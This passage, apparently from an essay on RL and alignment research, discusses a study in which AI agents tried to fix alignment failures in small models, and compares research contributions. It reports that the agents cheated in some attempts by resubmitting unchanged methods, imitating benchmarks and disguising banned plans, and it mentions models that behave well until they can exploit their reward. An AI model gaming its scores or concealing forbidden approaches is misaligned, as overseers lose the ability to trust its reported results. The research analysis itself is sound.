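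The delays also put a cautious company at a disadvantage if its competitors do not accept them. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared standards, under which companies would prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards.

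### Competition from automated researchers

AI systems may soon do much of this work themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

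(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8, this share is 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares across benchmarks, which multiplies them together and takes a root. With shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so a method could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark. The rules also banned copying answers from stronger models, and an automatic check rejected methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

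The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the study's rate of about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for that long would cost about $130, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

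Chen and colleagues warn that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the human researchers could not see a score and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each problem, while the humans had only about four ideas per problem. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas with the same feedback, and would then retest every winner with new random seeds.

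The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these attempts resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, and others built training data to imitate a benchmark or disguised a banned plan. None became a reported result. A benchmark score is a reward for the agent that does the research, so when research is automated, that agent can engage in reward hacking, as can the model it trains.

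Human researchers therefore have less left to contribute on problems that already have good benchmarks. On power seeking, 95% of the agents' methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, and it is no longer clear that choosing a suitable loss and dataset for a known problem requires a person. But people had chosen the problems and checked the benchmarks, and optimising only one benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised. The study also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive RL on other tasks, after which the constitution training of Khursheed and colleagues partly failed.

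### Which contributions help alignment most

One way to distinguish contributions to capability from contributions to alignment is by their effect when the reward is flawed. Work that helps only when the reward is right mostly improves capability, while work that finds or corrects flaws in the reward does more for alignment.

| Contribution | When the reward is accurate | When the reward is flawed |
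|---|---|---|
| Faster policy updates | Good answers sooner | The flaw does harm sooner |
| Audits of which behaviours earn reward | Evidence for a safety case | A chance to fix the flaw before it spreads |
| Better feedback on answers that people struggle to judge | Little change | A more accurate reward |
| Tests of whether safety training survives later RL | Reassurance | Warning before deployment |

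Most of the work Christiano lists as promising passes this test. He favours research on getting models to answer correctly when people cannot easily judge the answers, and on cases where a model seems to know something it does not tell people. He also wants small, controlled examples of dangerous failures, such as a model that behaves well until it can exploit its reward, so that researchers can study them safely.

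Rare failures, another item on his list, suit RL researchers because finding them is an exploration problem. If a model does something disastrous in one completion out of a million, a run of 100,000 completions has a 90% chance of never sampling it, and a reward model can't penalise a completion that is never sampled. Training against such a failure therefore requires deliberately searching for it. Techniques for finding rare good completions could do this with the reward reversed, but a company that only wants a more popular chatbot has less reason to pay for the search.

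Research on optimisers can still help alignment indirectly. When a trained model misbehaves, an unstable algorithm makes it hard to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. With a reliable algorithm, a team can rule out the training and examine the reward. But a reliable algorithm is just as useful to a team that never checks its reward, so Christiano's demand for a specific argument applies to optimiser research more than to any other work in the table.
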